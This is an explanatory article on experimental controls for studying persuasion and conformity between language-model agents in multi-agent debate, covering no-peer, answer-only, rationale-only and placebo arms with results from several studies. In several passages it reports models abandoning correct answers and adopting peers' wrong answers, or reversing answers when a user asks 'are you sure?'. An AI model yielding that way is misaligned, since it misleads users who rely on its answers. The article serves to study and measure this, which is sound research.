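# Placebo and rationale-only controls in experiments on persuasion between language-model agents

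## Why a changed answer does not show that an agent was persuaded

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents, each running on its own prompt, answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Developers use debate in the hope that agents will catch one another's mistakes. Researchers also use it to study persuasion between models, which requires several arms, or versions of the experiment that differ only in what an agent reads before it answers again. Some arms, like the dummy pill in a drug trial, replace a peer's message with text that contains no argument, to measure how much answers would have changed anyway.

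Suppose one agent (the receiver) answers B to a multiple-choice question, reads a two-paragraph argument for C from another agent (the peer), and then answers C on its next try. The transcript would look the same whether the argument persuaded the receiver, the receiver switched merely because the peer chose C, or it would have answered C on a second try with no message at all.

### One round of debate

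In round 0, each agent answers the question without seeing the others' responses, giving some reasoning and a final answer. The experimenter's program then builds a new prompt for each agent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of one model. Each agent's new prompt contains the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of the other two. In round 1, each agent writes a new response to this prompt, ending in a final answer. The program repeats this exchange for three rounds in the main runs and twelve in a longer one. The use of three agents follows earlier work by Du and colleagues (2023).

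*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this design, with five copies of GPT-4o and a single round of exchange. The prompts in its different arms differ only in what they include from the other agents. Every prompt contains the same role instruction, the question with its options, the agent's previous answer, and a request to reconsider. The version without peers contains nothing else. Another version adds four lines with the other agents' answers, and the fullest adds both those lines and four blocks of the agents' reasoning.

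The template includes the receiver's earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so in the fullest version the receiver reads four arguments from other agents and none of its own. Batra and colleagues also measure the effect of peer reasoning, but under rather different conditions, because they give the receiver its whole previous response.

In these experiments, the receiving model keeps nothing between calls except what is in its prompt, so "reading a peer" just means having the peer's text in the prompt. An experimenter can therefore delete or swap any part of the message and run the model again from the same first answer, which is impossible with a person who has already heard the argument.

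### What else could turn B into C

An agent that answers B and then C may have changed its answer by chance alone. A language model usually draws its output from a probability distribution, and a hosted model's output can vary even when the temperature, the setting that governs this randomness, is zero. Hao and colleagues gave five agents identical first prompts at a temperature of zero, and the agents still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. In a separate check, which made three identical calls for each of 198 difficult science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed.

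Being asked again is a cause of its own, since the request can hint that something was wrong with the first answer. With the previous answer held fixed, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers in the same study, and an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. (In the main experiment 37% of answers changed with no peer in sight.)

A peer's message brings several things at once. It lengthens the prompt and gives the model more prose to continue from, whatever the prose is about. Even without reasons, it shows that another solver reached C. It also identifies that solver, if only as "Agent 2". Batra and colleagues showed that labels matter by presenting a peer's response, word for word, as the receiver's own previous one. Relabelling the text shifted the receiver's preference toward it 39 to 45 times as much as putting the same text elsewhere in the prompt did.

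Only after all of this comes the argument itself, the reasons the peer gives for C.

An exposure effect is a change in an agent's answer that comes from seeing peer text or a peer's position, regardless of the reasons given. A persuasion effect is a change that depends on the content of the argument and disappears when the experimenter removes or replaces that content. Changes caused by chance or repeated asking are neither, because they also occur without a peer.

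A changed answer is also not always a case of adoption, which is a change to the answer that a peer gave. When Hao and colleagues showed receivers only their peers' answers, 2,436 receivers changed their answers, and 295 of them switched to an answer that no peer had proposed.

### The arms and what they subtract

A peer's message has two parts that an experimenter can show or hide, the answer and the argument. That gives four arms:

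| | No argument shown | Argument shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer hidden** | Content-free placebo: neutral filler, or reasoning about another problem | Rationale-only arm: the peer's reasoning without its stated final answer |
| **Answer shown** | Answer-only arm: the peer's answer and no reason for it | Full-message arm: answer and reasoning, as in ordinary debate |

The no-peer arm is not part of the grid. In this arm, the receiver answers again without seeing anything from anyone else. Papers call this reflection, self-reflection or self-correction. Both arms in the "no argument" column count as placebos, although few of the papers use that word. Papers instead call the content-free kind filler or noise, and the answer-only kind "stance-only".

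Each cause then has a comparison that isolates it, at least on paper:

- The no-peer arm against the receiver's first answer gives chance and repeated asking together. Repeating the original call word for word shows how much is chance.
- The content-free placebo against the no-peer arm gives the effect of extra text.
- The answer-only arm against the content-free placebo gives the effect of the peer's position.
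- The rationale-only arm against the content-free placebo gives the effect of the argument on a receiver that has not seen the peer's stated answer.
- The full-message arm against the answer-only arm gives the effect of the argument on a receiver that has.

Peer identity has no cell. Experimenters either hold it constant across arms or vary it as a separate factor.

In practice, subtracting one arm's results from another's does not cleanly isolate the effect of the answer or the reasons. A bare answer is a few tokens long and a rationale may be hundreds, so a full message differs from an answer-only message in length as well as reasons unless the experimenter pads the shorter one. Rationale-only arms suffer from answer leakage, where the reasoning reveals the conclusion even without the final-answer line, for example by ruling out A, B and D on a four-option question.

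Subtracting one arm's result from another's gives a difference in rates over many cases, which does not explain why a single agent changed its answer. Hao and colleagues also label individual cases. They count a receiver as showing "strict conformity" if it held its answer in the no-peer arm but switched to a peer's answer in the answer-only arm (960 of the 3,277 that held). But each label rests on one call per arm, and a receiver that held its answer in one no-peer call might have changed it in the next. The labels describe patterns of response, as Hao and colleagues note, and do not establish why any particular receiver switched.

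### Measuring movement short of a change

Counting adoptions misses a receiver that leans toward C and still answers B. The adoption margin picks this up. At the point where a model is about to write its answer letter, it assigns a probability to each option. A log-probability is the logarithm of such a probability: zero for a certainty, and more negative as the option becomes less likely. If the receiver's earlier answer was X and the peer's answer is Y, Batra and colleagues define the margin as

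$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

To measure the margin, the researchers append the start of a final-answer line to the prompt and take the model's log-probabilities for the option letters at that point. A negative margin means that the model still assigns a higher probability to its old answer than to the peer's.

Here is the B and C case with invented numbers:

| Arm | p(B) | p(C) | Margin | Preferred answer |
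|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peer | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | B |
| Answer-only | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.41 | B |
| Full message | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.51 | C |

A count of changed answers would attribute the whole effect to the full message and none to the bare answer. But the bare answer raised the receiver's log-odds of C against B by 0.69, which doubles the odds. This was an exposure effect, too small to change the receiver's answer. The argument, with its extra text, raised the log-odds by a further 0.92.

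The measure compares only two options, so it can rise while the model is moving toward another option, D. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Batra and colleagues also tested whether the effects of answer and argument add up. They measured how far the answer-only and rationale-only messages each moved the margin from its no-peer value, then compared the sum of these movements with the movement under the full message. The two matched closely on Qwen3.5-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B the sum was 0.69 logits smaller than the full message's effect, and on Gemma-4-E4B it was 0.43 logits larger (logits are the log-odds scale used in the table). For these last two models, the argument's contribution has no single value, because it depends on whether the peer's answer is also shown.

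### The same problem in research on people

Social psychologists met this difficulty decades earlier. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1956, a participant judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several confederates of the experimenter state their answers without giving reasons. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Stiff and Mongeau (2016) report in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* that people working alone were right more than 99% of the time, while in the group over 35% of judgments on those 12 trials were wrong and more than three quarters of participants conformed at least once. In the terms used here, Asch compared an answer-only arm with a no-peer arm and found a large exposure effect.

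Much later work uses Deutsch and Gerard's (1955) distinction between normative influence, which works through the wish to be accepted by others, and informational influence, which works through taking what others say as evidence about reality. If peers are usually right, then a peer's bare answer is evidence, and a receiver that moves toward it may be responding sensibly. Matching normative influence to answers and informational influence to arguments is therefore only approximate, though Hao and colleagues draw a parallel of this sort. An answer-only arm measures how much a stated position moves receivers, but doesn't show which kind of influence moved them.

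The closest human precedent for the grid is research on group polarization, the tendency of a group to come out of discussion further along in the direction it already leaned. One explanation, social comparison, is that people shift once they learn where the others stand. Another is that they hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already prefers. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations by observing ordinary discussion, because anyone who offers an argument also reveals a position. Conversely, a bare statement of opinion may bring to mind the arguments for it. Stiff and Mongeau credit both points to Boster (1990). Both also apply to language models, since an argument can reveal the answer it supports (answer leakage), and it is doubtful whether any answer-only arm is free of argument.

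To separate the effect of arguments from the effect of other people's positions, Boster and Mayer (1984) showed participants videotaped discussions and independently varied the number of arguments on each side and the share of members who held each position. Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of polarization experiments found average effects, expressed as correlations, of 0.44 for social comparison and 0.75 for persuasive arguments. Isenberg concluded that the two processes are distinct but almost always occur together outside the laboratory.

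Burnstein and Vinokur, who had been testing the rival theories since 1973, maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone, rather than two processes, suffice to explain polarization. Sanders and Baron (1977) had objected that comparison supplies the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. If something like that holds for language models, the two effects will not be additive, which is compatible with the Llama result above. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a case where the theories make opposite predictions. When a group is split evenly between two sides, social comparison theory predicts that discussion will widen the gap, while persuasive arguments theory predicts that discussion will narrow it.

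Repeated asking has a human counterpart. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it, and found that repeatedly expressing an attitude made it more extreme. Part of what looks like group influence may therefore come from people repeating their own views.

Stiff and Mongeau use the term "mere exposure effect" when people shift after seeing only the positions of others. In psychology, the term more often refers to Robert Zajonc's finding that people come to like things they have encountered before, which is a different phenomenon from the exposure effect defined above.

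### Persuasion and correctness

None of the arms shows whether a receiver was right to change its answer. Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible false rationale that another model had written for that question. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases without the rationale and in 87.0% with it. The researchers had selected these cases for their susceptibility, so the rates reveal little about ordinary debate, and the rationales also made the messages longer. Still, adoption was also higher with the rationale for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (37.2%, up from 20.0%) and Qwen3-Plus (54.4%, up from 23.4%).

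The results from ordinary debate are similar. In the main experiment, 487 receivers kept their answer both in the no-peer arm and when they saw only their peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer when they could also read the reasoning. These cases are about the strongest evidence of persuasion that a count of changed answers can provide. Of these receivers, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. Yet bare answers, which contain no argument, raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions from 42.17% in the no-peer arm to 44.48%.

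## The no-peer arm: how often agents change when simply asked again

An experimenter builds a no-peer arm by deleting the peers' messages from the debate prompt and keeping everything else, including the receiver's saved first answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses the same method for its self-correction arm.

Removing the peers' answers can change how the receiver interprets the rest of the prompt. Hao and colleagues end every prompt with a request to reconsider "based on the above information", which includes four other answers in a debate prompt but only the question and the receiver's own answer in the no-peer prompt. Without the other answers, the request may be a stronger hint that the receiver's answer was wrong.

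The saved answer makes the arms comparable, but only for one round. Hao and colleagues run a single round, so every arm starts from the same first answer. Batra and colleagues run their reflection arm for as many rounds as the debate, and each agent carries its own latest response forward. By round 2, a reflecting agent and its counterpart in the debate may be revising quite different texts. This design suits studying how communication affects a group over time, but it makes it harder to say why one receiver changed its answer in round 3.

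### How often GPT-4o changed its answers

Hao and colleagues count agent-question pairs, where a pair is one of the five GPT-4o agents on one question. They kept only the questions on which the five first answers differed, since elsewhere no peer has a different answer to offer. That left 1,040 questions with complete records, or 5,200 pairs, from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering academic subjects. They repeated the experiment on 105 disputed questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The share of answers that changed was:

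| Arm | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No peer | 36.98% | 39.24% |
| Answer-only (four peers' answers) | 46.85% | 46.48% |
| Full message (answers and reasoning) | 50.56% | 51.05% |

On MMLU-Pro, the peers' messages raised the rate of changed answers by only 13.6 percentage points. An experimenter who ran only the full-message arm would see half of all answers change and might well attribute all of those changes to the debate.

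These rates apply to questions on which copies of one model already disagree, where its answers are least settled. The wording test described earlier covered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, including those with unanimous answers, and a similar request changed only 16.7% of answers in that test.

On MMLU-Pro, 727 of the no-peer changes went from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong and 744 from one wrong answer to another. Asking again therefore raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions from 36.88% to 42.17%. With full messages, accuracy reached 45.87%, so simply asking again produced more than half of the apparent benefit of debate to individual agents.

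The totals that Hao and colleagues report also show how the no-peer and answer-only arms line up pair by pair:

| | Changed when shown peers' answers | Held when shown peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed with no peer** | 1,342 | 581 |
| **Held with no peer** | 1,094 | 2,183 |

The rise of about 10 points between these arms is the net effect of 1,094 pairs that changed only when the peers' answers were present and 581 that changed only when they were absent. Some of the 581 may be cases where the receiver kept its answer because it saw a peer agree. But even if the peers' answers had no effect, chance would put roughly equal numbers of pairs in each group.

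Hao and colleagues build their main measure from the bottom row. Of its 1,094 changes, 960 meet their definition of strict conformity, because the receiver switched to a peer's answer. Dividing by all the pairs that held gives the rate:

$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{N_{\text{strict}}}{N_{\text{stable}}} = \frac{960}{3277} = 29.3\%$$

The 95% interval is 27.5% to 31.2%, and the GPQA-Diamond figure is almost the same, at 29.2% (93 of 319). Of the 2,183 pairs that kept their answer in both arms, 1,687 also kept it in the full-message arm.

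### The rate depends on the request and on the model

The rate at which models change their answers when asked again varies. In the wording test, replacing "answer again" with "reconsider" raised it by 7.9 points (95% interval 4.4 to 11.6).

Even the 8.8% that changed under "answer again" is well below the 22.4% disagreement between fresh first answers to the same questions. Showing a receiver its earlier answer seems to make it more likely to repeat that answer. So the change rate in a no-peer arm and the disagreement rate between fresh first answers are not interchangeable.

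Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed almost all chance from the measurement. They tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets, reading the probabilities of the answer letters and taking the most probable letter each time. An identical prompt should then give an identical answer, so any change comes from the new text. When asked to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines of neutral reminders, such as advice to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%.

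Harsher requests can change more answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That question comes from a user and openly challenges the answer, so it is a poor baseline for debate unless the debate prompt contains the same challenge. The wording of the request has to match across arms.

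The no-peer rate varies even more between models than between wordings. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, it was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus also changed far fewer answers when it saw its peers' answers (47.83%) than when it saw none. Hao and colleagues suggest that this model is very unstable when asked to reconsider and that the peers' answers constrain it. If so, the no-peer rate cannot be treated as background noise and subtracted from the rates in the other arms. For Qwen3-Plus, that subtraction would imply that peers lowered the rate of change by 26 points, even though some receivers clearly did switch to their peers' answers.

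### One stable call does not make a stable agent

Restricting the count to pairs that held their answer alone looks like a way around this, but a pair that held once may still change on the next call. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much that can matter. Suppose that half of all pairs change their answer with probability 0.70 on every no-peer call, and the other half with probability 0.04. The average is 0.37, as in the MMLU-Pro experiment. Take 1,000 pairs and run the no-peer prompt once:

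- Of the 500 unsteady pairs, 150 hold their answer.
- Of the 500 steady pairs, 480 hold.

An experimenter now has 630 "stable" pairs. Running the same prompt again from the same saved answers changes 105 of the 150 and about 19 of the 480. In total, 124 of the 630 pairs (about 20%) change with no peer involved in either call.

More generally, let $\mu$ be the average probability of changing on a no-peer call and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that probability across pairs. Among pairs that held once, the expected share that changes on a second identical call is

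$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}.$$

If every pair has the same probability of changing, the variance is zero and the share is the full 37%, which is higher than the strict-conformity rate. If some pairs always change and the rest never do, the share is zero. A single no-peer run determines $\mu$ but not $\sigma^2$, so it isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

The truth is probably somewhere between the extremes. In the repeated first calls on GPQA-Diamond, all of the disagreement came from 62 of the 198 questions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured run-to-run variation across several types of hardware and found that it matters a good deal for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. This is a reason to expect that some answers will change easily when the question is repeated and others will hardly change at all.

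The count of strict conformity also requires the new answer to match a peer's, but this filters out few random changes when the peers are copies of the receiver. Suppose a model usually answers C to some question but sometimes answers B. The receiver said B first, and most of its four peers, drawing from the same distribution, said C. If the receiver simply answers again, it is likely to say C too and will appear to have followed the majority.

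Hao and colleagues have a result that shows this happening. In one of their tests with constructed peer messages, receivers in the no-peer arm chose the exact wrong answer that the peer would have argued for in 8.2% of 500 cases, without having seen it. (In nearly half of the cases the prompt assigned the receiver a correct "previous answer" that it had not really given, so some receivers may have been going back to their own first choice.)

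The same reasoning weakens what looks like strong evidence of social pressure. Among receivers that were right at first and kept their answer when asked again alone, 68.4% switched to a wrong peer answer when none of the four peers agreed with them, compared with 6.3% when three agreed. Conformity would produce this difference, but a receiver that disagrees with all its copies has probably given an untypical answer and would be the most likely to change it anyway.

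The evidence is mixed on how much of the 29.3% is drift of this kind. Across the three models, the strict-conformity rate rises with the no-peer rate. The reported counts give strict-conformity rates of about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 29% for GPT-4o and 39% for Qwen3-Plus. Drift would produce that ordering, although three models is a small sample.

However, results at different temperatures suggest that strict conformity isn't mostly drift. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 on GPQA-Diamond increased GPT-4o's no-peer rate from 39% to 47%, but strict conformity fell from 29% to 27%, when it should have risen if it were mostly drift. Hao and colleagues also held the receivers and their first answers fixed and varied only the peers' answers. Receivers that started out wrong ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct and 89.2% of the time when three were. Drift can't explain a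 difference that large, so peers' answers do move receivers, but the size of the effect in ordinary debate remains uncertain.

### Running the no-peer arm twice

The remedy is a duplicate no-peer arm. The experimenter runs the no-peer prompt twice from each saved answer and uses the first call only to select the pairs that held. The second call then takes the place of the answer-only arm. The experimenter applies the same rule to it, counting the receivers that move to an answer a peer gave, although these receivers never saw the peers' answers. What the peers' answers add is the difference:

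$$P(\text{adoption, answer-only} \mid \text{held once}) - P(\text{match, second no-peer call} \mid \text{held once}).$$

To continue the invented example, if four fifths of the changes on the second call happened to match a peer's answer, the second term would be about 16%. The exposure effect would then account for 13 or 14 points of the 29.3%.

An experimenter who doesn't select stable pairs doesn't need the duplicate for this purpose. They can fairly estimate the average effect from one call per arm by taking the share of all 5,200 pairs that moved to a peer's answer and subtracting the share that gave a peer's answer with no peer shown. Because this is an average, receivers that become more stable when they see a peer agree will partly offset those that switch to a peer's answer.

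A second no-peer run is cheap because its prompts are short. Based on the token counts of Hao and colleagues, it would have added about 11% to the cost of their main experiment. Running everything three times would have cost about $7,500 in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), so the paper ran all eight baseline settings three times to estimate the noise and then repeated only selected comparisons.

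Two calls are enough to correct a rate, but classifying a particular agent takes more. A receiver that changes its answer on one call in five will keep it on a single call 80% of the time, on five calls in a row 33% of the time, and on twenty in a row about 1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues, who study how models give in to a user's objection, take twenty samples per question in every arm and report the proportion. They note that if a model gives in on 20% of draws, its most likely response is to keep its answer, so a single call set to return the most likely response would show no effect.

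Hao and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They reply that the labels only describe response patterns, which is a fair defence of the labels, and they list the reliance on one no-peer call among the study's limitations. But the limitation they describe is that the method may miss cases of adoption, because a receiver that would have followed its peers is not counted if it happens to change alone. The invented example shows the opposite error, in which drift is counted as conformity. They also set out to find how much of the change is "attributable" to peers beyond instability, which is a causal question that cannot be answered from response patterns.

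Another of their checks shows that an answer an agent keeps in one call may not hold in the next. They selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept an assigned correct answer both alone and after seeing a peer's wrong one. In new calls on the same cases, it chose the wrong answer 45.5% of the time when shown only the peer's answer. The prompts and materials had also changed, so instability is not the only possible explanation.

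### Replaying a conversation with nothing changed

The same precaution applies when agents talk at length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested whether rewording one player's speeches, without changing their content, would change how other agents voted in Werewolf. In this game, players discuss who among them is secretly a werewolf and vote each day to eliminate a suspect. The researchers saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's speeches reworded. They also replayed it twice for each player and day with no rewording.

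Without any rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game in one experiment and 16.0% in the other. Rewording changed few votes beyond that. When the researchers rewrote a player's speeches in simpler language, about 16.3% of votes differed, only 2.1 points more than in the control. No effect on votes or night-time actions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who compared only the reworded games with the originals would have seen about one vote in six change, and could easily have attributed this to the wording.

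In this control, the program reuses the saved discussion only up to the chosen player's first speech, and the agents generate everything after that again. A small early difference can therefore change the rest of the day's discussion. This makes the control the right baseline for Li and colleagues' reworded games, which vary in the same way. But because the 14% to 16% rate includes the effects of these changes in discussion, it does not estimate how often an agent would change its vote after reading an identical conversation.

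### What the arm shows about groups

Developers who use debate usually want a better final answer from the group, and here too the no-peer arm is the proper comparison. Hao and colleagues took a majority vote of the five agents on all 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions:

| Procedure | Majority accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No peer, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
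| Answer-only, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full message, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate gains 1.1 points over the vote on first answers. Asking every agent again without showing it anything (the no-peer arm) gains exactly as much, and debate uses 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference between the two is plus or minus 0.59 points, so either could have a small advantage. The gains are equal because moving from the no-peer arm to full messages corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

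The tie is compatible with the improvement in individual accuracy on the disputed questions, because many individual improvements don't change a majority vote. If three of five agents are right and they persuade a fourth in debate, individual accuracy goes up but the group's answer stays the same.

Batra and colleagues made a similar comparison after three rounds of debate between three copies of a smaller, open-weight model. Debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points on both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, though the interval for Llama includes zero. They included only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at the start and at the end. Without that restriction, the gain looks closer to three points, because unreadable first answers count against the vote.

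The paper describes the vote as matched to debate in compute, but under its protocol a vote takes three calls per question and a three-round debate takes twelve. The reflection arm does match debate in number of calls. Against reflection, the gains on Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive, and Llama's gain was larger because reflection had made Llama less accurate. With GPT-4o, asking again helped. Reflection can therefore be an easy or a hard baseline to beat, depending on the model, so it makes sense to report the plain vote next to it.

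Debate had a clearer effect on shared mistakes. After three rounds, all three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions in the debate arm, compared with 6.6% in the reflection arm. For Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. The increases were 3.1 percentage points for Qwen (calculated from unrounded figures), 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma.

This can happen while accuracy rises slightly, because debate often turns a two-to-one split into unanimity. On questions that began with that split, debating groups became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflecting ones, and in 73% to 83% of cases they settled on the answer that already had two supporters. If that answer was wrong, the majority vote was already wrong, so accuracy does not fall. But the group loses the dissenting answer, which might have prompted a user to check.

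To put a number on this loss of independence, Batra and colleagues score each agent as right or wrong on each question and estimate the correlation $\rho$ between agents' scores. The average of $n$ scores with equal variance and correlation $\rho$ has the same variance as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For three agents, the number of effective voters is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

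Three agents count as three effective voters if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By the formula, these values correspond to a correlation of at least 0.9 after debate and about 0.2 to 0.4 after reflection.

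A value near one does not necessarily mean that debate did harm. If the agents reliably spread the correct answer whenever one of them had it, they would also end up right or wrong together, and the formula would still give a single voter. The unanimous errors and small gains in accuracy suggest that this was not the main reason for the low value here. In either case, a user who sees three agents agree after a long debate has little more evidence than one agent's answer would provide.

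## Content-free placebos: filling the peer's place with text that says nothing about the question

Deleting the peers' messages removes their answers and arguments, but it also shortens the prompt and removes both a repeated format the agent could copy and any sign that anyone else has answered. In *The Cost of Consensus*, each debating agent reads an instruction to "consider what other team members said", followed by nine blocks of text, each with a final answer, a confidence score and a short rationale. On arithmetic problems, the prompts for a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents totaled about 15,800 tokens per problem with these blocks and about 3,100 in the no-peer arm, which omits them.

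Any of these differences could change an answer, so a content-free placebo replaces only the peer's text and keeps as much of the rest of the debate prompt as possible.

### Three ways to fill the space

Suppose a tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute, and the question is how long it takes to become a quarter full. The receiver chose B, 30 minutes. The peer's message reads: "The tank has to lose three quarters of its 240 litres, which is 180. At 8 litres a minute, that takes 22.5 minutes. Answer: C." An experimenter could replace it with any of these:

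| Placebo | Text in the peer's place |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler | "The library stands at the end of a quiet street. Visitors leave their coats by the door and collect them on the way out." |
| Neutral placeholder | "Peer's reasoning: N/A. Peer's answer: N/A." |
| Unrelated rationale | "The coat costs 60 pounds before the sale. A quarter of 60 is 15, so the sale price is 45 pounds. Answer: B." |

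Neutral filler can match the real message's length exactly if the experimenter counts tokens with the receiver's tokenizer. It also keeps the message's position in the prompt and any label above it. But filler such as a passage about a library looks nothing like a solution, so the receiver might disregard it as an obvious mistake. The placebo would then control for the number of tokens but not for the effect of reading something that resembles a peer's work.

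Filler that stays closer to the task has the opposite problem. The neutral reminders in Hu and Qu's tests said nothing about the solution, but they were still a request to reconsider and made models abandon more correct answers. (Some researchers put filler in the receiver's own reasoning instead, which tests something else.)

A placeholder such as "N/A" keeps the headings and instructions of the debate prompt, is identical for every question, and cannot contain a hint about the solution. However, it is not matched in length to a real peer response, and a peer that answers "N/A" may suggest that the question is hard or has no answer.

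An unrelated rationale is usually a real message that a peer wrote about another question. It keeps the style, layout, apparent confidence and rough length of a solver's message. It can also carry over content that bears on the new question, as the example in the table shows. The coat problem involves taking a quarter away from a total, a step the tank problem also needs. The letter B, which referred to a price in the coat problem, is the receiver's own earlier answer to the tank problem, so the message may look like agreement. On a four-option test, every letter is a possible answer, so an unrelated rationale that keeps its final line is a weak answer-only message with a random answer. Large whole-number answers rarely coincide in this way.

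The simplest way to produce unrelated rationales is to shuffle the messages among the questions so that no question keeps its own, which is called a derangement. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a control of this type for agents that exchange internal states. Shuffling gives the two arms the same messages across the whole experiment, so they have the same average length and mixture of good and bad reasoning, and differ only in how messages are paired with questions. On any single question, the original and shuffled messages can still differ greatly in length unless the experimenter shuffles within groups of similar length.

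### Unrelated rationales in a ten-agent debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna call their placebo "noise", although it consists of coherent reasoning. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds, and the agents answered alone in the first. In the next two, each debating agent read its nine peers' answers and rationales, starting with the most confident peer's. Each rationale was cut to 140 tokens. In the placebo arm, the rationales came from agents working on other problems in the same dataset. In the self-correction arm, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The team's answer was the most common of the ten.

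The researchers used two benchmarks. GSM-Hard consists of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard is their own selection of multiple-choice questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. They ran every question three times, and the percentages of correct answers after the third round were:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Single agent | Self-correction | Unrelated rationales | Debate |
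|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,017 | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

The single-agent column reports one answer from one agent rather than a vote of ten, so it is not a matched control. The other three columns can be used to split the loss from debate into the part that occurs with unrelated text and the part added by peers' messages about the question. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's debating teams scored 27.6 points below its self-correcting teams. Teams given unrelated rationales scored 17.0 points below the self-correcting teams, so more than half of the loss occurred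 even when the peers' text had nothing to do with the problem. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, unrelated text accounted for only 1.7 of the 6.0 points lost, and peers' messages about the question accounted for the rest.

Most of these differences are uncertain. The 95% intervals are about ±1.7 points for Qwen on GSM-Hard and ±5 to 6 points elsewhere, and they appear to treat three runs of one question as three independent questions, which would make them too narrow. The researchers tested debate only against whichever control scored best, so it was tested directly against the placebo only once, for Qwen on GSM-Hard, where the 4.4-point difference was significant (p < 0.001).

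The placebo's small lead over self-correction in that row probably doesn't mean that reading unrelated arithmetic helps in general. The lead shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, self-correcting teams did better, scoring 63.0% compared with 59.0% for teams that read unrelated rationales.

The placebo arm is more informative about agreement. On both benchmarks, the share of Qwen and Llama agents giving their team's most common answer was 10 to 28 percentage points higher in debate than with unrelated rationales. Unrelated rationales didn't raise that share above the self-correction level in any of the six settings. The increase in agreement therefore comes from peers' messages about the same question rather than from extra text.

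Qwen2.5-7B agents gave up a correct answer on GSM-Hard about as often in debate (6.9%) as with unrelated rationales (7.1%) or in self-correction (6.2%). Without the controls, a reader might have attributed the whole 6.9% to bad arguments from peers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report how often an agent's answer matched the most common answer among the peers it had read. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, they matched 73.4% of the time in debate and 1.3% with unrelated rationales. On MMLU-Hard, the rates with unrelated rationales were 24% to 25%, about chance for four options. So agents did not copy answers from other problems.

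To establish a baseline for adoption, an experimenter has to compare the placebo arm's answers with the real peers' answers to the same question, as with the duplicate no-peer arm. The 1.3% figure is the wrong baseline because copies of one model often agree without reading one another. In the self-correction arm, for example, 73.0% of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer on GSM-Hard.

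### Is the unrelated-rationale arm a conservative bound?

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe their placebo as a conservative upper bound on the effect of changing the prompt without adding relevant content. They argue that rationales about other problems may still contain useful arithmetic steps or formatting, which would raise accuracy in the placebo arm. If debate still outperformed the placebo, the gain would be more convincing.

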